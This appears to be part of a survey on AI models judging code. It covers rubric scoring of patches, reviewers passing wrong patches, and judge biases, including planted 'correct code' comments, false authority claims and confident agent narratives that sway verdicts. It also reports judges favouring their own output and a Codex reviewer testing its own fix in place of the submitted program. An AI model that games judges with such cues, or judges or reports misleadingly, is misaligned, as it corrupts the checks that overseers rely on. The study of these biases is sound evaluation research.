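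Letting the judge run code did not solve the problem either. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review the audited HumanEval programs and allowed it to run Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that, which doesn't test whether the original needed fixing. A grader that runs the submitted program on well-chosen inputs could do better, which is the idea behind combining tests with judges.

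### Patches to large projects

A patch to a large project is harder to judge than a short function because its effect depends on code outside the changed lines. Gerek and colleagues try to put some of that context in the rubric. An AI agent explores the project as it was before the fix and writes criteria, usually about ten per task, that name the relevant functions and behaviour. The agent knows how many lines the reference patch changed, which sets the rubric's approximate length, but does not see the patch itself. A separate judge, GPT-5.4, then receives the issue, the patch being graded and the criteria, but has no access to the rest of the project. Writing a rubric costs about 25 cents, and judging each patch costs about half a cent.

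The researchers scored 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted to SWE-bench Verified and compared the scores with the test results. The scores have no pass mark, so the researchers measured how well they ranked passing patches above failing ones, using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single task, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher score than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

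Suppose two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.6, and two failing patches score 0.7 and 0.3. There are four ways to pair a passing patch with a failing one. The passing patch scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75.

The mean AUROC was 0.826 across the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, 5,834 patches in total. The ordering of patches was perfect on 109 tasks and no better than chance on 35. The mean was 0.838 on tasks the researchers had not used to tune the instructions for writing rubrics.

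These figures show that the score is useful for ranking patches to the same task, but it is not reliable for judging a single patch. Passing patches scored 0.84 on average and failing ones 0.51, but 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. A pass mark of 0.5 would also reject 47 of the 500 reference patches.

Comparing scores across tasks is even riskier, because each task has its own rubric. Judging a patch again with the same rubric barely changed its score, but writing a new rubric for the same task changed the score by about 0.11 on average.

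In some disagreements, the judge was clearly wrong. One patch to the astronomy library Astropy contained a badly indented line that stopped the code from loading, yet the judge gave the patch 0.94. In a Django task, four patches made the same one-line change to a setting, but the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

In other cases the tests were at fault. The hidden test for the Django date field requires "0-0-0", so nine patches that stopped the crash in another reasonable way failed it, though the judge gave each a perfect 1.0. None of the fifteen systems solved that task, so it is left out of the AUROC, but similar faults in other tasks' tests can lower the judge's AUROC.

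### Patches that had already passed the tests

A judge is most useful where the tests have failed to catch an error. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied such cases using 90 AI-written patches to Django that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classed 55 of the patches as wrong, mainly because they failed the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS*. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. Unlike a text-only judge, these reviewers could read the whole project and run code, including their own tests.

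| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting missed 25 of the 55 wrong patches. About one in six test-passing Django patches fails the stricter tests, so without a reviewer 83.3% of the patches would be correct. Accepting only the patches that Opus approves at high effort would raise that to 91.2%.

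Many of these false acceptances are disputable because the tests may have required more than the issue did. A model compared each wrong patch with its issue and classified the tested behaviour as clearly required in 6 cases, unclear in 14 and not required in 32. The other 3 patches had no failing test to check. At high effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 clear cases, 7 of the 14 unclear ones and 17 of the 32 classified as not required. The true false acceptance rate could therefore be well below 45%, but six clear cases are too few to estimate it, and no person checked the model's classification.

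Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those written reviews, they described the defect that the stricter test catches but passed the patch anyway, perhaps because they judged that the issue did not require anything else.

Familiarity with a project did not seem to help. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official fixes from the issue text alone, and for 38 of 67 issues it reproduced every changed line that the issue did not already contain. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had fully reproduced and 31% for those it had reproduced in part. The groups are small and may differ in difficulty, but Opus may have compared the patches with memorized fixes instead of checking them against the issues.

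### Why accuracy on short functions does not carry over

Claude Haiku 5.5 was one of the six judges that together accepted about 1% of buggy short programs, but it accepted at least half of the wrong Django patches at every setting. Several differences between the short programs and the patches help explain the gap.

A judge grading a short function has nearly all the information it needs, because it sees the whole program and a description that often includes examples. A patch changes a few lines in a project with thousands of others, and the issue may describe only a symptom. But missing context cannot be the full explanation, because Shen and colleagues' reviewers could open any file.

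The short programs and the patches also contain different kinds of errors. Most bugs in the short programs are small faults planted in code that otherwise works, so the judge can find the mistake in the code itself. A wrong patch often handles only the reported case or the cases in the original tests, and *SWE-ABS* found this in most of the faulty patches it sorted. To catch such an error, the judge has to think of an input that neither the issue nor the patch mentions, then decide whether the developers would want it handled.

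The contrast is sharper because the two sets of code were selected differently. The buggy short programs all fail existing tests, while the Django patches were included in the study because they had passed the ordinary tests. A judge that reviews code before any tests run will see many obvious failures and look more accurate than one that sees only code that has already passed. The effect appears in Gerek and colleagues' scores, where failing patches that passed none of the tests for the requested fix averaged 0.47 and those that passed some of them averaged 0.72, much closer to the 0.84 of fully successful patches.

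Stronger models also make errors that are harder to spot, even in short programs. Jiang and colleagues counted how often a judge preferred a correct program to every faulty one among five attempts at the same contest problem. The best judge did so 82% of the time for programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the best result for programs written by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was 44%. On SWE-bench Verified, the average rubric scores of passing and failing patches differed by 0.48 for the weakest of the fifteen systems and by 0.06 for the strongest. Over-strict tests probably account for part of that narrowing, since they cause a larger share of a strong system's failures. The rest suggests that a judge that can tell good patches from bad ones today may do so less well when a better model writes them.

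## Order, length, claimed authority and self-preference

Judge models make some mistakes for reasons unrelated to the code. They may prefer the answer they read first, the longer answer, the one with an impressive endorsement or the one they wrote themselves. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but these biases consistently push verdicts in the same direction and can change a system's score or rank.

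Researchers test for a bias by changing one thing that should not matter, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the verdicts change. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this procedure for twelve biases in a framework called CALM. They found that advanced models performed well overall but still had significant biases on certain tasks. CALM tests judges on general tasks, and *Bias in the Loop* adapts its list of biases to code.

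### Twelve biases, tested on the same pairs of answers

*Bias in the Loop* reuses CodeJudgeBench's pairs of correct and faulty answers. The judge works out its own answer, compares the two it was given, and picks the better one. The researchers tested eleven of the biases by adding to the prompt a short note describing each answer. They tested order by only swapping the answers.

Each pair appeared once with the correct answer first and once with it second, while the note stayed with whichever answer came first. The note therefore supported the correct answer half the time and the faulty one the other half. A judge with no bias towards either position or the note should pick the first answer about 50% of the time. These are the shares for the program-writing task, calculated from the published accuracies:

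| Bias in CALM | Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picks it | Qwen3-4B picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | None | 58% | 46% |
| Sentiment | Has a confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% |
| Refinement | Is a revision edited for clarity and correctness | 85% | 56% |
| Authority | Follows a standard expert handbook | 77% | 50% |
| Chain of thought | Gives step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 52% |
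| Compassion fade (reacting to model names) | Comes from the well-known model AlphaCode2 | 64% | 47% |
| Self-enhancement | Comes from the judge's own model family | 59% | 47% |
| Bandwagon | Has a style that 90% of developers preferred | 56% | 43% |
| Distraction | Includes rich formatting and trivia | 52% | 42% |
| Fallacy oversight | Focuses on the final answer, with brief or noisy reasoning | 46% | 47% |
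| Diversity | Comes from "minority groups" | 45% | 43% |
| Verbosity | Is long and highly detailed | 29% | 39% |

The effect of a note is the difference between its row and the top row. The notes strongly affected Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code. Describing the first answer's tone as confident raised that answer's share from 58% to 92%. For Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, no note changed the share by more than ten points. Both models became less likely to choose an answer described as long and detailed.

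The Qwen3-4B figures need some caution because the model gave a usable verdict on only 44% of all pairs. In many other cases it kept writing until it ran out of space or solved the programming problem without judging the answers. The accuracy figures leave those cases out.

### Why a misleading note can raise accuracy

A note can make a judge look more accurate if it happens to describe the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy on the program-writing task shows how:

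| Note about the first answer | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The second column shows that the judge was mostly following the note about tone. The first column alone would suggest that the note had improved the judge by 32 points. If a judge ignored the code and picked the described answer with probability q, its accuracy would be q when the note described the correct answer and 1 − q when it described the faulty one, which averages to exactly 50%. With q = 0.92, these accuracies are very close to the measured results.

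A verdict can also become correct for a poor reason. In one problem, programs had to find the smallest total change that would make every number in a list equal to the same palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. The correct program, shown first, checked only the 1,000 palindromes closest to the list's median. Without a note, Qwen3-4B chose the faulty program on the grounds that this shortcut might miss the best answer. When given a note that the first program came with step-by-step reasoning, it judged that program efficient and correct for the examples, and chose it. The verdict counts as correct, although neither reason shows that the shortcut always finds the best answer.

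Notes can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Across two identical runs of the program-writing task, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict for 58.6% of pairs without a note and 86.1% with the note about tone. In this case, the judge scores higher on a repeat test because it repeats the same bias.

### A problem with the GPT results

*Bias in the Loop* also reports results for a GPT model, but only with the correct answer first, because of the cost. When GPT had to choose the correct expected output for a test, its accuracy without a note was 77.46%. The paper's introduction says distraction reduced this to 62.51%, but the results table lists 62.51% for the note naming AlphaCode2 and 60.96% for distraction.

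The GPT results have a more serious problem. For all 33 combinations of note and task, GPT's accuracy changes from its no-note baseline by the same amount as Qwen3-4B's, to the hundredth of a percentage point. Distraction, for example, lowers both models' accuracy on test outputs by 16.50 points. Separate measurements of two models would not match this closely. The GPT figures look like Qwen3-4B's figures with a constant added for each task, so they are not good evidence about how a GPT judge behaves. Without them, the paper's evidence comes from two small open models.

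### Order

Order bias, or position bias, is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Its direction depends on the judge. Moving the correct program from first to second place lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy from 61.0% to 44.3% but raised Qwen3-4B's from 67.5% to 75.4%. A correction that works for one judge could therefore make another worse.

Order also affects larger models, with shifts of up to 14 points among Jiang and colleagues' judges. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) still includes order among the biases it aims to correct.

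The usual control for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. Suppose the judge compares the two median programs, where Program A is correct and Program B fails on lists of even length. If it picks Program A in both orders, Program A wins. If it picks whichever program comes first, its verdict changes with the order and does not show which program is better.

Zheng and colleagues proposed counting a flipped verdict as a tie, which works for a leaderboard that averages many comparisons but does not help someone who has to accept one of two patches. *Bias in the Loop* recommends treating a flip as a reason to get more evidence, by running tests where possible or asking a person. It also suggests that the person form an opinion before seeing the judge's verdict, which could influence them.

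A verdict that survives the swap can still be wrong. If Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's two verdicts on each pair were independent, its accuracies of 61.0% and 44.3% would give these results:

- It would pick the correct program both times in 0.610 × 0.443 = 27% of pairs.
- It would pick the faulty program both times in 0.390 × 0.557 = 22% of pairs.
- Its verdict would flip in the remaining 51%.

Only 55% of the judge's stable verdicts would be correct. Real verdicts on the same pair are not fully independent, but swapping the order of the answers cannot make a judge better at telling which one is correct.

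Some flips are also noise. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B often changed its verdict even when given the same answers in the same order, so a fair test of order bias should repeat the original order as well as the swapped one. Swapping also has no effect on biases that depend on the answer itself, such as length bias. Scoring each answer separately avoids order bias but produces many ties.

### Length

Length bias is a tendency to rate longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing useful. The direct way to isolate it is to pad an answer without changing its content. The verbosity note in *Bias in the Loop* instead only tells the judge that an answer is long. Both Qwen models judged answers less favourably when the note described them as long, but they might still favour an answer that really was longer.

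People also reward length and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, longer answers and those with more headings, lists and bold text tend to win. Researchers often check judge models by measuring how well they agree with people, but if both prefer longer answers, this check will not reveal the bias.

In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a statistical correction called style control. It estimates the strength of each model and the effect of style at the same time:

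P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·Δstyle)

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models, Δstyle is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

Suppose Δstyle is the difference in length divided by the combined length. If Model A's answer has 300 words and Model B's has 100, then Δstyle is (300 − 100)/400 = 0.5. With γ = 0.8, the style term γ·Δstyle is 0.4. If the two models are equally strong, βA − βB = 0, and the formula gives:

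P(A beats B) = σ(0.4) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

Model A would win 60% of the votes and Model B 40%, entirely because of length. A leaderboard without the style term would therefore rank Model A higher. Adding the term can separate the effect of style from β, so that β alone determines the ranking. In practice, each style feature, such as length or the number of headings, has its own γ.

The correction works only if style varies enough. If Model A always wrote 300 words and Model B always wrote 100, the votes between them could not show whether people preferred Model A's content or its length. Anyone applying the correction would have to estimate γ from other pairs of models and assume that the same value applied to this pair. The correction also does not adjust for unmeasured aspects of style.

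A program may also be longer because it handles an extra case, and the formula cannot distinguish those lines from padding. If longer programs in a data set are more often correct, controlling for length can remove some of the credit they deserve.

*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* extends this approach to judge models, using a family of regression models that covers individual scores as well as pairwise choices. These regressions estimate how much a judge prefers longer answers or answers from its own model family, with a margin of error for each, and can simulate how much judges would agree without those biases. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated examples.

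*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* corrects the judge's confidence after it gives its verdicts. When a well-calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The method tries to make this true within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own family. It reduced calibration errors even for groups the researchers had not specified, and it improved the judge's predictions. But the judge here is predicting which answer a person would prefer, so the correction can't remove a preference for longer answers that people share. For code, the judge's confidence could be calibrated against test results instead, although tests have errors too.

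### Claimed authority

Authority bias is the tendency to credit an answer because of who supposedly wrote or endorsed it. Researchers isolate it by adding a claim about authorship or endorsement without changing the answer. When the prompt included a note that the first program followed an expert handbook, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy as a judge was 78.1% if that program was correct and 23.9% if it was faulty. There are three other notes with related claims: that the answer came from a famous model, that most developers liked its style, and that it was a refined version of the other answer.

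These claims can bias a judge for or against the answer they describe, so the effect has to be measured for each judge and task. On program-writing and repair tasks, Qwen3-4B picked the first answer slightly more often when a note cited the handbook, but on test-output prediction it did so slightly less often. Naming AlphaCode2 reduced the first answer's share on test-output prediction from 44% to 35%. Both Qwen models are small, so these numbers may not apply to the strongest current judges.

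The claim about refinement is especially relevant to coding agents, which may write a patch, revise it, and use a judge to choose which version to submit. If the prompt calls the second version "refined", it implies that this version is better before the judge reads any code. In the table above, that description raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's preference for an answer from 58% to 85%, whether or not the answer was correct.

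The simplest control is to remove names, endorsements and version labels from the prompt and call the answers A and B. This removes information that the grading system adds, but not claims in the submission itself, such as a comment saying that an expert has checked the code.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour answers because it wrote them. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may often prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing a judge's scores for its own and other models' answers does not separate bias from real differences in quality, so the paper compares the judge's scores for its own answers with a separate estimate of their quality.

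Interest in self-preference grew after 2024, when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the paper found that leading models could recognise their own text and preferred it, and that models better at recognising it preferred it more strongly. Further training strengthened both the recognition and the preference. These results suggested that models favoured their text because they recognised it.

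A commenter on a forum post about the paper offered a simpler explanation. A model judges an answer by implicitly answering the question itself and comparing the two answers. Two copies of one model tend to give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, so the judge will often agree with its own work even if it cannot identify who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations in two steps. First, they use test results or another standard to identify when the judge's answer was really better than a reference answer from another model. A vote for itself in those cases is earned, and a vote for itself in the other cases is unearned. If w is the share of cases where the judge's answer is better, e is how often it votes for itself in those cases, and u is how often it votes for itself in the rest, then:

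bias = (1 − w)·u − w·(1 − e)

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is good work that the judge failed to recognise. Suppose a judge's programs are better in 60% of cases (w = 0.6), and it votes for itself in 90% of those cases and in 30% of the others. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the unrecognised good work is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.06, so it can be smaller than the share of undeserved votes.

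The second step checks whether authorship caused those votes. Roytburg and colleagues keep the task and the reference answer but replace the judge's faulty answer with another model's faulty answer. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it is probably bad at judging that task rather than biased toward its own work. The researchers count only the extra votes for the judge's own answers as self-preference.

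The researchers applied this test to eleven judges on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra tests. On average, the judges gave a 33% probability to their own faulty program being the better one, but only 4.4 percentage points of that exceeded the level for other models' faulty programs. These are four of the judges:

| Judge | Vote for its own faulty program | Excess over other models' faulty programs, in points |
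|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |

Qwen2.5-3B voted for other models' faulty programs as often as its own, so its figure in the middle column, the highest there, overstates its bias. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own faulty programs about half as often as Qwen2.5-3B did, but it showed the largest real preference for its own work, although this result is based on only 45 problems. Seven of the eleven judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own work.

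Across all the tasks in the study, which also included mathematics, translation and general questions, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. When the researchers retested the 2024 finding about news summaries on two data sets, GPT-4 voted for its own weaker summaries 18 and 23 points less often than for other models' weaker summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker, so these labels are less reliable than the ones for code.

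The control may also remove some bias that matters. If a judge favors a style that it shares with other models, it will overrate their faulty answers along with its own. Subtracting its votes for those models' faulty answers isolates the effect of authorship, but the result excludes a style bias that could still distort a ranking.

### Self-preference in newer models

Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024, but newer models still show self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) compared six judges' scores with the judges' consensus and found that, taken together, the judges favoured their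 own answers.

The strongest current models also show signs of self-preference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work, so they were not simply recognising quality. But this comparison cannot show whether a model prefers its own writing, AI writing in general, or features that the human work happened to lack.

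Self-preference varies widely in size and direction. *UDA* (2025) found that on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family. Neither result concerns code, but both are a reason to measure each judge on the task at hand.

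The usual control is to choose a judge from a different company than the models it grades, as *DevBench* does. This removes direct self-preference, but the judge may still favour a model that was trained on similar data or writes in a similar way. If a leaderboard covers every major company, none of them can supply a neutral judge. Using several judges from different companies reduces the influence of any one model but does not remove biases they share.

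Hiding which model wrote each answer does not reliably stop a judge from favouring its own. According to *UDA*, large models tend to favour their own answers when the answers are anonymous, and do so less when they can see the real names. Small models show the opposite pattern. Asking the judge to reason before it votes is also unreliable. Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models.

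## Style bias when the judge reads code

The notes in *Bias in the Loop* were part of the judge's prompt, so whoever runs a grading system can remove them. Style is harder to remove because it is part of the code the judge has to read. To look for style bias, some researchers change the comments or names in a program and check whether the verdict changes. Others leave the code alone and compare the scores of AI systems that write in different styles. Planted comments strongly affected judges from 2024 and early 2025, but they barely affected a newer judge that grades with a rubric, though it still seems to favour some systems' style.

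### Planted comments and names

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected human-written solutions to beginner-level contest problems, with 200 problems for each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they chose one correct solution and one that ran but gave wrong answers, and they deleted all existing comments. They then made six changes, one at a time, that leave a program's behaviour the same:

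- a comment at the top that reads "correct code"
- a comment claiming that an expert wrote the program
- a comment claiming that a beginner wrote it
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- variable names replaced with 24 random letters
- an extra function that the program never uses.

The judge received the task and the program, reasoned briefly, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". Moon and colleagues first released the study in May 2025 with six judges, and the 2026 version adds two models specialised in code. These are the results for four of the judges on Python, calculated from the published accuracies. Each cell gives the share of correct programs accepted, then the share of wrong programs accepted:

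| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 36.9% | 79.7% / 36.5% | 64.2% / 19.3% | 49.0% / 16.5% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% / 49.0% | 88.1% / 48.2% | 82.8% / 34.7% | 83.3% / 41.9% |
| Expert author | 84.6% / 39.2% | 81.3% / 39.8% | 63.2% / 18.7% | 46.2% / 16.5% |
| Long random names | 87.3% / 44.6% | 84.3% / 48.2% | 73.0% / 31.0% | 50.0% / 18.1% |
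| Unused function | 77.7% / 32.8% | 81.6% / 43.2% | 60.7% / 19.8% | 44.4% / 17.2% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% / 29.0% | 76.0% / 32.2% | 53.2% / 13.2% | 49.5% / 15.1% |
| Misleading comments | 60.5% / 17.5% | 68.8% / 23.5% | 48.7% / 14.5% | 24.5% / 7.0% |

The "correct code" comment made all six original judges accept more programs in every language, whether or not the programs worked. Moon and colleagues call this a positive bias. A judge's accuracy on correct programs is the share it accepts, and its accuracy on wrong programs is the share it rejects. Anything that makes a judge more likely to accept programs therefore raises its accuracy on correct code and lowers it on wrong code, even if it provides no evidence about whether the code works.

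A comment that biases a judge toward accepting code can raise the overall accuracy of a judge that starts out too strict. Llama 3.1 70B rejected about half of the correct Python programs in their original form. Adding the "correct code" comment raised its accuracy across correct and wrong programs together from 66% to 71%. The comment also made the judge accept more than twice as many wrong programs, which overall accuracy alone doesn't show.

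Misleading comments had the opposite effect and were the most damaging change for GPT-4o, lowering its accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. In one case that Moon and colleagues examined, a judge used a comment's false description in its reasoning to justify rejecting a correct program.

Claims about the author had less effect than the words "correct code". Saying that an expert wrote the program barely changed most verdicts, while saying that a beginner wrote it usually made judges stricter. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Misleading comments changed accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 points for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. CodeLlama-34B, one of the two specialised models, accepted nearly 98% of the wrong Python programs that carried the "correct code" comment.

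Long random names usually made judges more lenient. Moon and colleagues tested names of different lengths with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. One-letter names made it stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that the judge may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Better naming doesn't explain the leniency, because random letters are harder for a person to follow than the original names.

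Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. With eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%. The additions also made the code more than five times as long, so the effect could come from apparent complexity, length, or both.

### Why writing tests first did not cure the bias

Comments don't affect whether a program passes hidden tests, so it seems reasonable to have the judge write tests before it gives a verdict. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code. The model wrote at least three test cases from the task description. It then received those tests and the program, and worked through the tests to reach a verdict.

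The bias shrank but did not disappear when the judge used tests. Misleading comments lowered accuracy on correct programs by 3.3 points, compared with 10.8 under the ordinary prompt. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by about 8 points, as before, and acceptance of wrong ones by 6.7 points, down from 11.7. The judge's overall accuracy on unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected more correct ones.

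The method did not remove the bias, because nobody ran the tests. The judge predicted each result by reading the program, which still contained the planted comment. The expected results could also be wrong, since the same model had worked them out.

Newer models have superseded all of these judges. Even without a planted cue, GPT-4o accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs, while Farrag's six current judges accepted about 1% of buggy short programs. The programs differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A judge that finds the bug should be harder to sway with a comment, so the effects are probably smaller today. How much smaller can't be determined from the 2025 results.

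### Cues around the code in newer models

More recent evidence comes from security reviews. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability. The code stayed the same, and only the text around it changed. Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version:

- The author was a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.
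- The prompt stressed the cost of false alarms or the cost of a missed flaw.
- An earlier automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable.

One of the test sets paired 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples with 435 harmless counterparts. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model flagged code under the alarming version, first for vulnerable code and then for harmless code:

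| Model | Author | Stakes | Earlier analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +18 / +18 | +35 / +37 | +41 / +45 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4 / −6 | +21 / +22 | −9 / −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +14 / +19 | +28 / +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +20 / +21 | +4 / +5 |

The two numbers in each cell are close, the same pattern Moon and colleagues found. The cues made models more or less likely to report a vulnerability without making them better at finding one. Across models and cues, each extra point of correct detection came with about one extra point of false alarms.

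The explanations support this reading. GPT-5.2 flagged code more often when the author was described as an expert, including nine vulnerable samples that it had passed both when no author was mentioned and when the author was described as a junior. Only two of its nine explanations identified the real flaw. Two others were partly right, and five were clearly wrong.

Some of these changes in verdict are reasonable. An earlier analysis is evidence about the code, and a reviewer who learns that missed flaws have serious consequences has good reason to flag doubtful cases. The author's identity is the closest of the three to style bias, and the commercial models were fairly resistant to it. GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini shifted by less than 5 points on vulnerable C and C++ code, while the five open models shifted by 13 to 24. A small average shift can still hide many changed verdicts. Claude changed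 its verdict on 27 vulnerable samples when the author changed, but the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

Cues about the author also mattered more when the flaw was harder to see. They shifted detection by an average of 17 points for flaws that require following a program's state, such as using memory after it has been freed, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The same may be true of ordinary bugs, in which case judges would be easiest to influence on the subtle errors that tests also miss. However, the study limited explanations to ten words, and models that can reason at length might be harder to influence.

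Coding agents also write about their own work. *R2E-Gym*, a 2025 study of software agents, trained graders to assess patches without running them and found that the graders performed worse when they saw only the final patch, without the agent's written thoughts. Those thoughts can contain real evidence, such as the result of a test the agent ran, but a confident account of a faulty patch can also mislead the grader.

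### Tidy code with serious faults

Judges also overrate faulty code when nobody has planted a cue. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated real code bases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. It gave high marks in three cases with serious faults:

- A backend service repeatedly reserved memory and never released it, which would eventually crash it under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1.
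- A user-interface component never closed its event subscriptions, so memory use kept growing. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.
- A library contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling approvingly as defensive.

Wahi attributes these scores to the code's tidy appearance. In the first two cases, the scores could also be high because memory leaks are hard to spot in a large code base. Showing that tidiness caused the high scores would require scoring an untidy version with the same faults. In the third case, the judge identified the relevant code but classed a harmful practice as a good one.

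Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the rubric's definitions, capped the scores for known types of defect and added checking steps, but the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores stayed between 43% and 46%. Asking for the rationale before the score raised agreement to 52%. With 54 code bases, that is five more matches than in the previous round and three more than with the original rubric. This is weak evidence of better agreement with people, partly because another model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores, after calibration against human scores.

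### The styles that models produce unprompted

If a judge consistently gives higher scores to one AI system's coding style, that system gains an advantage on every leaderboard based on the judge's scores. A system's *style offset* is the part of its average judge score, positive or negative, that comes from its usual coding style rather than from how well its code works.

In *The effort halo*, Faros AI audits its own judge for style bias. The judge grades code against a rubric without running the code, a method that Gerek and colleagues, also at Faros AI, validated against test results. Faros AI concludes that the bias is measurable and correctable. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it uses this judge in the coding-model evaluations it sells.

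The audit compares patches that failed their tests, starting with 217 SWE-bench Pro tasks that seven models had all attempted. The average score of a model's failed patches ranged from 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash. A failed patch can still be nearly right, so Faros AI next kept only patches that had passed none of the task's tests. On these patches, the highest-scoring model averaged 0.86 but had solved only 16% of the tasks. A model that had solved 33% scored lower, although people at Faros AI who read its failed patches judged them closer to valid solutions.

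Faros AI also compared *coding harnesses*, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and submit a patch. On SWE-bench Verified, failed patches by GPT-4o averaged 0.61 with a harness called Agentless and 0.40 with one called SWE-agent. The averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.68 and 0.47, the same gap of 0.21.

### What did not cause the difference

Models whose failed patches scored higher than expected also wrote more comments, so Faros AI tested whether the comments were responsible. It changed the comments in failed patches, left the executable code identical, and had the judge score both versions:

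| Change to failed patches | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Add neutral comments or comments that repeat the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Add comments claiming that the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Remove the model's own comments | −0.006 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Comments correlated with high scores but did not cause them.

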